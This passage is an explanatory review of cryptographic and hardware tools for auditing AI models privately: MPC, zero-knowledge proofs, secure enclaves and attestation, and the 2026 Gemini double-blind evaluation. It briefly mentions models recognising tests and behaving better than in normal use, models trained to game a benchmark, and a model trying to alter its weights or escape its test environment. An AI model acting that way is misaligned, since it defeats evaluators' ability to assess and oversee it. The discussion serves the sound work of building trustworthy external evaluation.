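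In the simplest accounting, ε adds up over repeated runs, so to keep the total at 0.5 over ten runs, the parties need ten times as much noise in each. This raises the typical error to 14 points. The guarantee also protects only single questions, so the results can still reveal a topic that comes up in thirty of them. The parties must generate the noise inside the protocol, because anyone who knew it could subtract it.

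Limiting the number of runs would often be simpler, but somebody has to set the limit. Somebody must also decide which computations count as tests, since an evaluator could propose one that outputs part of the weights. MPC helps enforce these decisions because nothing runs unless enough of the parties take part. Trask and colleagues suggest sharing this control with third parties such as funding bodies. But the protocol can't check whether a proposed computation is sensible, so the people who hold a veto have to read the code.

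### Comparing the tools

Zero-knowledge proofs and secure enclaves can fill some of these gaps. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For example, it can show that a given model produced a given output. A secure enclave is a protected area of a processor whose contents stay encrypted in memory and hidden from the machine's operator. Using enclaves is called confidential computing.

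| Tool | What it hides | What it proves | Whom one must trust | Cost on a large model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPC | Each party's inputs from the others | That the result is correct, but only to participants and only if the protocol withstands malicious parties | Enough of the other parties not to collude, or nobody else in the slower protocols | Minutes per token |
| Homomorphic encryption | The user's data from the server | Nothing by itself | The server to run the agreed computation | Minutes to hours per token |
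| Zero-knowledge proof | The prover's secrets, such as weights, from everyone else | That a stated computation produced the output | In some systems, at least one participant in a shared set-up | Impractical at tens of billions of parameters |
| Secure enclave | Everything inside it from the machine's operator | Which software is running | The chip's manufacturer, and anyone with physical access | About 1–3% slower if well configured |
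| Differential privacy | The effect of any one record on the output | Nothing | Whoever adds the noise | Almost no computing, but less accurate results |

Enclaves are the only tool in the table that hides both the model and the test while running at close to normal speed, but both sides have to trust the hardware.

### How attestation works

Neither side should send its secrets to an enclave without knowing what is running there. Attestation provides this information, in the form of a signed report from the enclave's hardware stating exactly which software it has loaded. For a secret test, it could work like this:

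1. The developer and the evaluator agree on a program that loads the model, asks the questions and outputs only the score. Both read the code and calculate its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anything in the code changes.
2. The processor loads the program into encrypted memory, using keys that the machine's operator never has, and takes its own hash of what it loaded.
3. The hardware signs a report containing this hash, with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. The graphics processor (GPU), which does most of the work, issues a report of its own.
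4. Each side checks the signatures and compares the reported hash with the one it calculated.
5. If they match, the developer sends the weights and the evaluator sends the questions. Both encrypt them with a public key that the enclave generated and that the signed report includes, so only the enclave can decrypt them.

The program can also output a hash of the weights. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes such "attestable audits", which let outsiders verify that a specific test was run on a specific model, without trusting the auditor's staff or computers. If the developer also serves the model from an enclave, customers can check that its hash matches the audited model's.

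*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) raised two difficulties with this plan. First, developers may change their models more often than anyone audits them, in which case the hash customers see will usually belong to an unaudited version. Second, all testing and normal use would have to run in enclaves, with an overhead large enough to restrict the method to a few critical systems.

More recent measurements largely remove the second difficulty. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran models on an eight-GPU machine with confidential computing on and then off. In well-configured set-ups, the protection slowed models by about 1% to 3%. A model with 229 billion parameters slowed by about 1.5% on four GPUs and 3% on eight. With standard software, the slowdown could be 30% to 40%. Training slowed by 10% to 13%.

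With confidential computing, the chips calculate as fast as before, but encrypting the data that passes between them adds delay. Each command from the main processor to a GPU takes about 12 microseconds longer, which matters when a model needs many commands for every token. In a simplified test with 181 commands per step, confidential computing made each step 2.4 times slower, but the slowdown was only 4% when the software recorded all the commands in advance and submitted them together. Training is harder to speed up because the GPUs constantly exchange large amounts of data that they have to encrypt.

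Asad and Grunseid work at a company called Confidential.ai, so they are not a neutral source. Neither is NVIDIA, which reports similarly low overhead but sells the chips. Still, the design of Asad and Grunseid's study is fair, since each comparison used the same machine and model files. The study covered only one machine and did not measure how long attestation takes. Models too large for one machine could slow down more.

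The study also took the security of enclaves for granted. Published physical attacks have weakened some of their guarantees.

### Proving a score without showing the model

Zero-knowledge proofs don't depend on secure hardware. In the system that South and colleagues built, the developer publishes a hash of the weights, runs the model on a test, and attaches a proof to each answer. The proof shows that a model with that hash gives that answer to that question. Anyone can check it without seeing the weights.

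To make such a proof, the developer's computer writes the intermediate values of the computation into a large table, along with equations the values must satisfy. If one step divides 17 by 5 and rounds down, the table contains the quotient 3 and the remainder 2, and the equations require that 17 = 5 × 3 + 2 and that the remainder is at least 0 and less than 5. The computer then encodes the table as polynomials and commits to them, so it can't change them later. The verifier checks the equations at a random point. Two different polynomials agree at only a few points, so a false table would almost certainly fail.

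Proofs of this kind are short and quick to check but very slow to generate. The largest language model in the experiments had 250,000 parameters, while the largest public models have about four million times as many. Proving a single token took about 46 minutes and required a 219-gigabyte key, though checking the proof took less than three seconds. At that rate, proving 1,000 one-token answers would take one machine 32 days. Faster systems for particular language models appeared in 2024, but *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* still describes proofs as computationally prohibitive for models with tens of billions of parameters.

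South and colleagues make up for some of this slowness by having the company answer customers at once and prove answers only when challenged. Customers can later challenge any answer they doubt, and the company must then prove that the model with the published hash could have produced it. If the company has secretly switched to a cheaper model that answers one prompt in ten differently, a customer who challenges 22 answers at random has a 90% chance of catching the switch. This assumes that the original model always gives the same answer to the same prompt. Language models often don't, which makes challenges harder to judge. Passing a challenge also shows only that the company has the tested model, since a different model might have given the customer the same answer.

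This addresses input and output verification, but it doesn't keep the test secret from the developer, who needs the questions to run the model and make the proofs. The proofs also reveal the model's general architecture.

### Audits of training data

Some questions are about how a developer made a model, such as whether the training data included copyrighted work. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) presents ZkAudit, a system that extends zero-knowledge proofs to training. The developer publishes cryptographic commitments to the training data and the final weights, and proves step by step that training on those data produced those weights. An auditor can later propose any function of the data and weights. If the developer agrees, it computes the function privately and publishes the result with a proof.

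The researchers tried this on image classifiers and a small film recommender:

| Audit | Cost |
|---|---|
| Whether the recommender suppresses a given film, to within 5 percentage points of its true rank | $0.42 |
| The same, to within 1 percentage point | $10.59 |
| Whether a set of 1,020 flower photographs contains copies of someone's work | $108 |
| How the recommender would behave if trained differently | $8,456 |

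The last audit costs the most because the developer has to prove two full training runs. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues point out that the average financial audit of a large US company costs $13 million, but that comparison makes their system look better than it should, because the recommender was trained on only about 900,000 film ratings. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes proofs of training as substantially harder than proofs of inference because training runs for a long time and is orders of magnitude more complex. MPC would have been no cheaper. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues estimate that using MPC with protection against malicious parties to train an eight-layer image network could require 5 petabytes of traffic and $450,000 in cloud fees.

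ZkAudit proves that the developer used the committed data, but it can't show whether those data are genuine. Someone could have planted harmful examples in them, or the developer could have prepared them incorrectly. An auditor would need other evidence to rule out either problem.

*Holding Secrets Accountable* (Lycklama, Viand and colleagues, 2024) deals with the related problem of how to investigate a suspicious prediction when the training data must stay private. Suppose several hospitals have trained a model together and a patient wants to know why it made a certain prediction. In the paper's system, Arc, the patient receives a receipt with each prediction that identifies the exact model and training data. If the patient asks for an audit, the hospitals and the model's owner enter the data and the model into an MPC protocol, which first checks them against the receipt. A hospital that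 had deleted some of its training records would fail this check. The protocol then runs an approved audit, such as a search for biased or corrupted records that influenced the prediction.

Arc combines MPC's input privacy with both kinds of verification. It withstands malicious parties as long as at least one of the computers running the audit follows the protocol, and it identifies anyone who sabotages the audit by dropping out. Its method of checking inputs is up to 10,000 times faster than the alternatives that Lycklama and colleagues tested. As with any MPC protocol, though, the data may have been wrong from the start. The result can also reveal some of the data, so someone has to choose carefully which audits to permit.

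### Proposed uses in AI governance

Bluemke and colleagues proposed five uses for these tools. Outside researchers could test a frontier model without receiving its weights. Customers could look up a model in a public registry of audits and get cryptographic evidence that the model answering them is the one listed. The maker of a therapy app could check whether its model breaks quality guidelines without reading anyone's conversations. Organisations that pooled their data or money to build a model could govern it jointly. Regulators could draw on a network in which different groups submit tests and model owners run them. Through this network, the maker of an education app could confirm that its version of a model is approved for use with children.

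Monitoring conversations would be the hardest of these to do with cryptography alone, because a monitor has to keep up with everything users write, while an evaluator can use just a few hundred questions.

Bluemke and colleagues also argue that the five uses need much of the same software, so developers should build it on open standards, as they did with the internet. Otherwise one company might own the audit system everyone relies on, or an audit recorded in one system might be impossible to check in another.

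Trask and Bluemke have both belonged to OpenMined, whose submission to a US government agency, *Response to the NTIA on AI Accountability*, argues that the tools are already mature enough to give outsiders access to AI systems. For large models, this claim is much easier to defend for enclaves than for MPC or zero-knowledge proofs.

### Misuse and false assurance

Trask and colleagues acknowledge that better control over information can also serve harmful purposes. A company could train an algorithm on people's online activity with perfect encryption and differential privacy, then use what it learned to manipulate them. Nobody's data would leak, and the company could truthfully advertise its respect for privacy. Without these tools, the privacy risk might have stopped the project.

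Trask and colleagues reply that the tools are "morally agnostic". The framework covers how to enforce a flow of information, and people have to decide separately whether the flow is a good one. In saying this, they concede most of the objection. Flow governance could help if the people affected had a say in the rules, but Trask and colleagues acknowledge that a system's designers may have quite different ideals from its users.

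The tools can also make a bad test look trustworthy. South and colleagues warn that a developer could train a model to do well on a particular benchmark and then serve that model. The proofs would be valid and the hashes would match even if the model behaved badly on everything outside the benchmark. They say that a proof is only as useful as the evaluation behind it, and that evaluators need better benchmarks. They add that if someone later suspects a problem the first test missed, the developer can be asked to prove how the same model does on a new test, although this would take as much computation as the original proof.

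## Evaluating AI models without revealing the model or the test

An outside evaluator often needs information that an AI developer wants to keep secret, and the evaluator has secrets of its own. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Position*, call this the mutual privacy problem and define it with four sets. Let P_M be the information that the model's owner wants to hide, and R_E the information that the evaluator needs from the owner. Let P_E be the information that the evaluator wants to hide, and R_M the information that the owner needs from the evaluator. There is a privacy problem if P_M and R_E overlap, and it is mutual if P_E and R_M overlap as well.

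| | Wants to hide | Needs from the other side |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Weights, architecture, training data and methods, details of safeguards, sometimes the exact version of the model | Assurance that the evaluator stays within agreed limits and keeps its systems secure |
| Evaluator | Test questions, methods and metrics | The exact version, a copy without safeguards, token probabilities, model internals, information about training |

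The developer needs to know that the evaluator isn't misusing the model, but it doesn't need to see the test questions. The easiest way to check is to watch the evaluation, which reveals the questions. A technology that provides this assurance without revealing them could remove the conflict. The goal is mutual privacy, which hides the evaluator's tests from the developer and the developer's secrets from the evaluator.

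### The case for secure computation

The case for using secure computation in evaluations rests on four claims:

1. Useful tests depend on secrets that each side holds.
2. Contracts and promises not to log prompts don't protect those secrets well enough.
3. The two sides can agree in advance on what to compute.
4. The result is informative about the model.

Evaluators want to keep their test questions secret because a model trained on them can score well without having the ability the test is meant to measure. Some questions, such as those about weapons, are also dangerous in themselves. Developers are reluctant to share their models' weights because they have spent tens of millions of dollars or more on training them. They are especially reluctant to share versions without safeguards, but evaluators need those versions to measure the most a model can do.

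Bucknall and colleagues answer two opposing views, one of which is that evaluations should be open so that the public can judge their quality. They find this compelling, but suggest that an official body could accredit evaluators instead, and that tests in less sensitive areas could be more open. Accreditation would help, although someone would have to check that body's work.

One argument for letting developers see evaluators' methods is that developers know their models best and could help. Anthropic made this point in 2023, after the evaluation group now called METR had audited one of its models. Bucknall and colleagues reply that developers can give evaluators more information about the model without seeing the test. Evaluators might still waste time rediscovering what the developer already knows, but they would stay independent. That tradeoff seems worthwhile when a test will inform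 a decision about release, but not in early research, where independence matters less.

The claim that promises are inadequate is harder to assess. Most outside evaluators use the developer's own interface, which lets the developer see every prompt. Some developers offer not to keep the data, but Bucknall and colleagues say it is unclear whether this offer applies to outside evaluations or whether anyone could verify it. The makers of ARC-AGI, a reasoning benchmark, therefore tested OpenAI's o3 only on a "semi-private" set of questions and held back the fully private set.

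There is less evidence that developers have broken such promises. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found signs of leaked benchmark questions in about half of 31 models, but that study looked at public mathematics benchmarks, which can get into training data without anyone breaking a promise. Google's Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) say in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that contracts and no-logging rules have long kept outside prompts confidential.

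Governments rely on agreements too. In May 2026 Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let a US government centre test their models before release, sometimes with safeguards reduced or removed, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. The better argument for technical protection is that an evaluator can't check whether a developer has kept to an agreement.

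The two sides can easily agree on the computation in advance if the test is a fixed list of questions. If the tester chooses each prompt after reading the last answer, they can instead agree on a program that answers a set number of prompts, whatever they are. Neither method works for questions about the company. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that many risks depend on procedures and controls, such as whether a company's monitoring covers every use of a model and how staff respond to worrying behaviour. Some of the worst risks may also arise while a company is using a model internally, long before release.

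The developer can also refuse an evaluation. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) notes that model owners could veto any research question in the projects it studied, and suggests that legislation could require owners to allow important research.

Even a perfectly confidential test may be uninformative. *Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) shows that people often use GPQA, a respected science benchmark, to support inflated claims about reasoning. Apollo Research (2026) warns that a model may recognise a test and behave better than it would in normal use. Hiding the questions from the developer doesn't prevent this, because the model still has to read them. *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (Brookings, 2026) considers how to ensure that outside evaluators' results are useful now that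 major companies have promised them access.

### Trials with cryptographic protocols

Microsoft researchers tried the idea on a medical model with EzPC, the open-source MPC library that now includes SIGMA. A team at Stanford University had trained a model with 7 million parameters to detect lung diseases in chest X-rays. Another research centre, CARING, wanted to know how accurate the model was on its 500 labelled patient images. With EzPC, they could test this without Stanford sharing the model or CARING sharing the images.

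The protocol ran between two ordinary cloud machines and took 15 minutes per image, about 3,000 times longer than without protection, according to Microsoft's *EzPC*. The whole test took five days and cost less than $100, and running all the images in parallel would have cut the time to 15 minutes. Hospitals and vendors often spend several months drafting legal agreements for such tests, so a five-day wait is acceptable. But a language model with 70 billion parameters is 10,000 times larger than the one tested, and the time and money MPC would require at that size are much harder to accept.

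One way to avoid that overhead is to run the model normally and use cryptography only to calculate the statistics. The United States government's *Privacy-Preserving Model Auditing* demonstrates this for a model owner who wants to compare the model's performance across groups of people but cannot access the sensitive data showing who belongs to which group. It uses Private Join and Compute, an open-source cryptographic protocol that matches records in two parties' tables and adds up values for the matches.

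Suppose a lender knows which applicants its model misjudged, and a government agency knows which applicants have a disability. The protocol can count the applicants with a disability and add up the model's errors among them. If there are 400 of them and 60 errors, the error rate for that group is 15%. Neither the lender nor the agency sees the other's records. This takes much less computation than private inference because the protocol only has to match records and add. However, it can't hide test questions from the model's owner, because the owner runs the model.

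### OpenMined's audits

The nonprofit OpenMined builds PySyft, an open-source Python library that lets outside researchers study data or models without receiving a copy. The researchers write code and, if the owner agrees to run it, receive the result. The protection PySyft offers depends on which of several technologies a project uses with it.

An early use came from the Christchurch Call, a group of governments, online companies and civil society organisations formed after the 2019 terrorist attack on mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand. In 2022 it launched the Initiative on Algorithmic Outcomes to help outsiders study recommendation algorithms. OpenMined worked with the French video platform Dailymotion in 2023 and ran similar projects with Twitter and LinkedIn.

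The researchers asked whether Dailymotion's algorithm promoted sexually suggestive videos more than others. Dailymotion loaded a secure server with data linking each video's title, tags and other details to how strongly the algorithm recommended it. The researchers couldn't see these data, so they wrote their analysis using made-up data in the same format, then sent Dailymotion the code with an explanation. Dailymotion approved the code and ran it on the real data. The researchers found that the algorithm did not disproportionately promote highly suggestive videos.

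Beers and Toner call this OpenMined's simplest arrangement. The data stayed on a server, and Dailymotion reviewed the researchers' code before it ran, so the arrangement needed neither MPC nor an enclave. This protected Dailymotion's data but gave the researchers no privacy, since the company read their question and code. The researchers also had to trust that the data were complete. Beers and Toner say later versions could include checks to stop a company from deleting records before an audit.

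In 2024 OpenMined tried to keep both the model and the test private, with Anthropic as the developer and the UK AI Safety Institute as the evaluator. It used a secure enclave on Microsoft's cloud, with an AMD processor and an NVIDIA H100 graphics processor. The model was GPT-2, a small public model from 2019 that stood in for one of Anthropic's own. The test was five rows from a public set of biology questions.

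Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that the two organisations took 28 minutes and 3 seconds to write, approve and run the evaluation, with everyone on the same call. (Beers and Toner say only that it took "under two hours".) Moving the files into the enclave, running the test and returning the result took only 71 seconds, about 4% of the 28 minutes. Human work took up nearly all the time, even though people were approving a simple test of a public model. Participants asked for something like the padlock icon in a web browser, so they wouldn't have to inspect every technical guarantee themselves.

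The pilot had two large gaps. The evaluator could see the model's architecture, which developers usually want to hide. The model and the questions were also public, so neither organisation had to trust the system with a real secret.

### The Gemini evaluation of 2026

In August 2026 Google DeepMind announced an evaluation in which both sides did have real secrets. The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, whose weights Google keeps private. Two evaluators tested it separately:

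- The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit organisation, used prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry group MLCommons. They came from a reserve that no model had ever processed, and covered weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime.
- Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own private prompts, which tried to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore.

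The work ran in a secure enclave on Google's cloud, with an Intel processor and one NVIDIA H100. PySyft managed the approvals. The procedure that Trask, Messing and colleagues describe goes roughly like this:

1. One party rents the enclave and starts it. That party can switch it off but has no other special powers over it.
2. Each side checks the enclave's attestation report.
3. If the evaluator needs something to develop its code on, the developer supplies a mock model.
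4. Each side uploads its code and its secrets. It can black out parts of the code that it doesn't want the other side to read.
5. Each side reviews the other's code, and the enclave runs nothing until both have approved.
6. The enclave runs the test and sends the result to whichever side the parties have chosen. It then shuts down.

Blacked-out code might copy the other side's secrets out of the enclave. But even secret code consists of ordinary operations, such as adding or multiplying tables of numbers, which are not secret themselves. So the enclave checks that the hidden parts call only functions on an approved list, none of which can send data out. The evaluator can then see that the hidden code cannot leak the prompts, without learning how the model works. The evaluator's own hidden code needs a stricter list, because it could otherwise copy some of the weights into the result.

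In the AVERI test, AVERI encrypted the prompts, and its staff decrypted and judged the answers, so it didn't have to put its grading method into the enclave. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* says that Google DeepMind couldn't see the prompts or the answers, and that the evaluators couldn't see the weights.

The technical report doesn't include scores or the number of prompts the evaluators used. It is evidence that two organisations can run such a test, but not of how safe the model is. All the organisations that took part also helped write the report.

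Trask, Messing and colleagues say that an enclave used in this way performs secure multi-party computation. Their example is Yao's two millionaires, who could each send their bank balance to an enclave running a program that announces who is richer and then deletes everything. They are right in terms of the goal, because the enclave takes the place of the trusted outsider in the ideal world.

But this enclave-based method is not a cryptographic MPC protocol, because it relies on a trusted third party. In secret sharing and garbled circuits, no single machine handles all the inputs in readable form. An enclave's processor does, so the inputs stay secret only as long as the chip keeps everyone else out. The report promises "cryptographic guarantees", and the method does use encryption and signatures, but these depend on the hardware working as its makers claim.

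### How much the evaluators had to trust Google

An enclave is supposed to be safe unless the cloud provider and the chip maker work together to break it. That is reassuring when the cloud provider has no stake in the test. In this pilot, Google owned both the cloud and the model, so the evaluators wanted to hide their prompts from the company running the machines.

The report acknowledges three weaknesses that increase the need to trust Google. First, Gemini uses some proprietary code that would have been too difficult to rewrite with open-source parts, so the evaluators couldn't inspect all of it or check it against the approved list. Second, outsiders can read the source code of the enclave's operating system, but they can't rebuild it and confirm that they get exactly the same program. Third, Google's own services checked and signed the attestation report.

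The uninspected code matters most. If it had contained a way to send prompts out, and no other layer of software had blocked it, Google could have read the prompts without help from Intel or NVIDIA. Nothing suggests that this happened, and AVERI knew about the problem and accepted it. Still, the evaluators had more than a promise but less than proof that their prompts would stay secret. An independent cloud and an independent attestation service would remove part of the problem. The 2024 pilot used a cloud that belonged to neither side, but it had no real secrets to protect.

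The name "double-blind evaluation" is also open to dispute, and "mutual privacy" is more accurate. In a double-blind medical trial, neither the patients nor the doctors know who is getting the real drug. Here, the evaluators knew they were testing Gemini, and Google knew who was testing it.

The EzPC trial had already protected both a model and a test set, so OpenMined's claim that every earlier AI evaluation had required one side to risk its secrets is too strong. The technical report's narrower claim, that this was the first such use of enclaves for one organisation's frontier-class model and another's closed benchmark, is more plausible.

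### Tests that remain untried

All these trials ran fairly simple computations on images, records or prompts. None tested an AI agent, which takes many actions in a row with tools such as a web browser. Testing one in an enclave would be harder, because an agent may need to contact other computers, while the enclave protects secrets by stopping data from leaving. Evaluators could put a simulated environment inside the enclave, but this wouldn't suit tests that need the live internet.

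Trask, Messing and colleagues speculate that enclaves could make tests of dangerous cyber abilities safer. They say that if a model tried to change its weights or escape its test environment, the enclave's hash would no longer match and the machine would stop at once. But the attestation they describe measures software as it loads, so catching a later change would also require continuous checks.

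The trials also did not let evaluators fine-tune a model or examine its internal calculations. Fine-tuning can show how easily someone could remove a model's safeguards. Examining the calculations, for which evaluators often want direct access to the weights, may help them tell whether a model is behaving well only because it has recognised a test. Apollo Research has suggested that privacy technologies could let evaluators run algorithms on a model's internals without being able to copy them. An enclave could do this in principle, but the two sides would have to agree on how much the results may reveal about the model's design.

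The approach is also untested on the largest models. The Gemini pilot used a single H100 with 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would need at least 13 H100s for its weights alone. Trask, Messing and colleagues list clusters of enclaves as the next step. The 2024 report warned that the timing of messages between processors in a cluster could leak information about a model, and called for research on the problem.

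Other evaluators want to work inside the companies instead. More than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter that asks all frontier developers to let independent evaluators examine their models, training, safeguards and serious incidents. It says the evaluators should have full editorial control and accept no payment that depends on their findings. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including Apollo Research and METR. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that they got less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September.

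Evaluators embedded in an AI company can investigate its procedures and early versions of its models, which no one has attempted in a trial of secure computation. But if they run a secret test on the company's ordinary computers, the company can read the questions.
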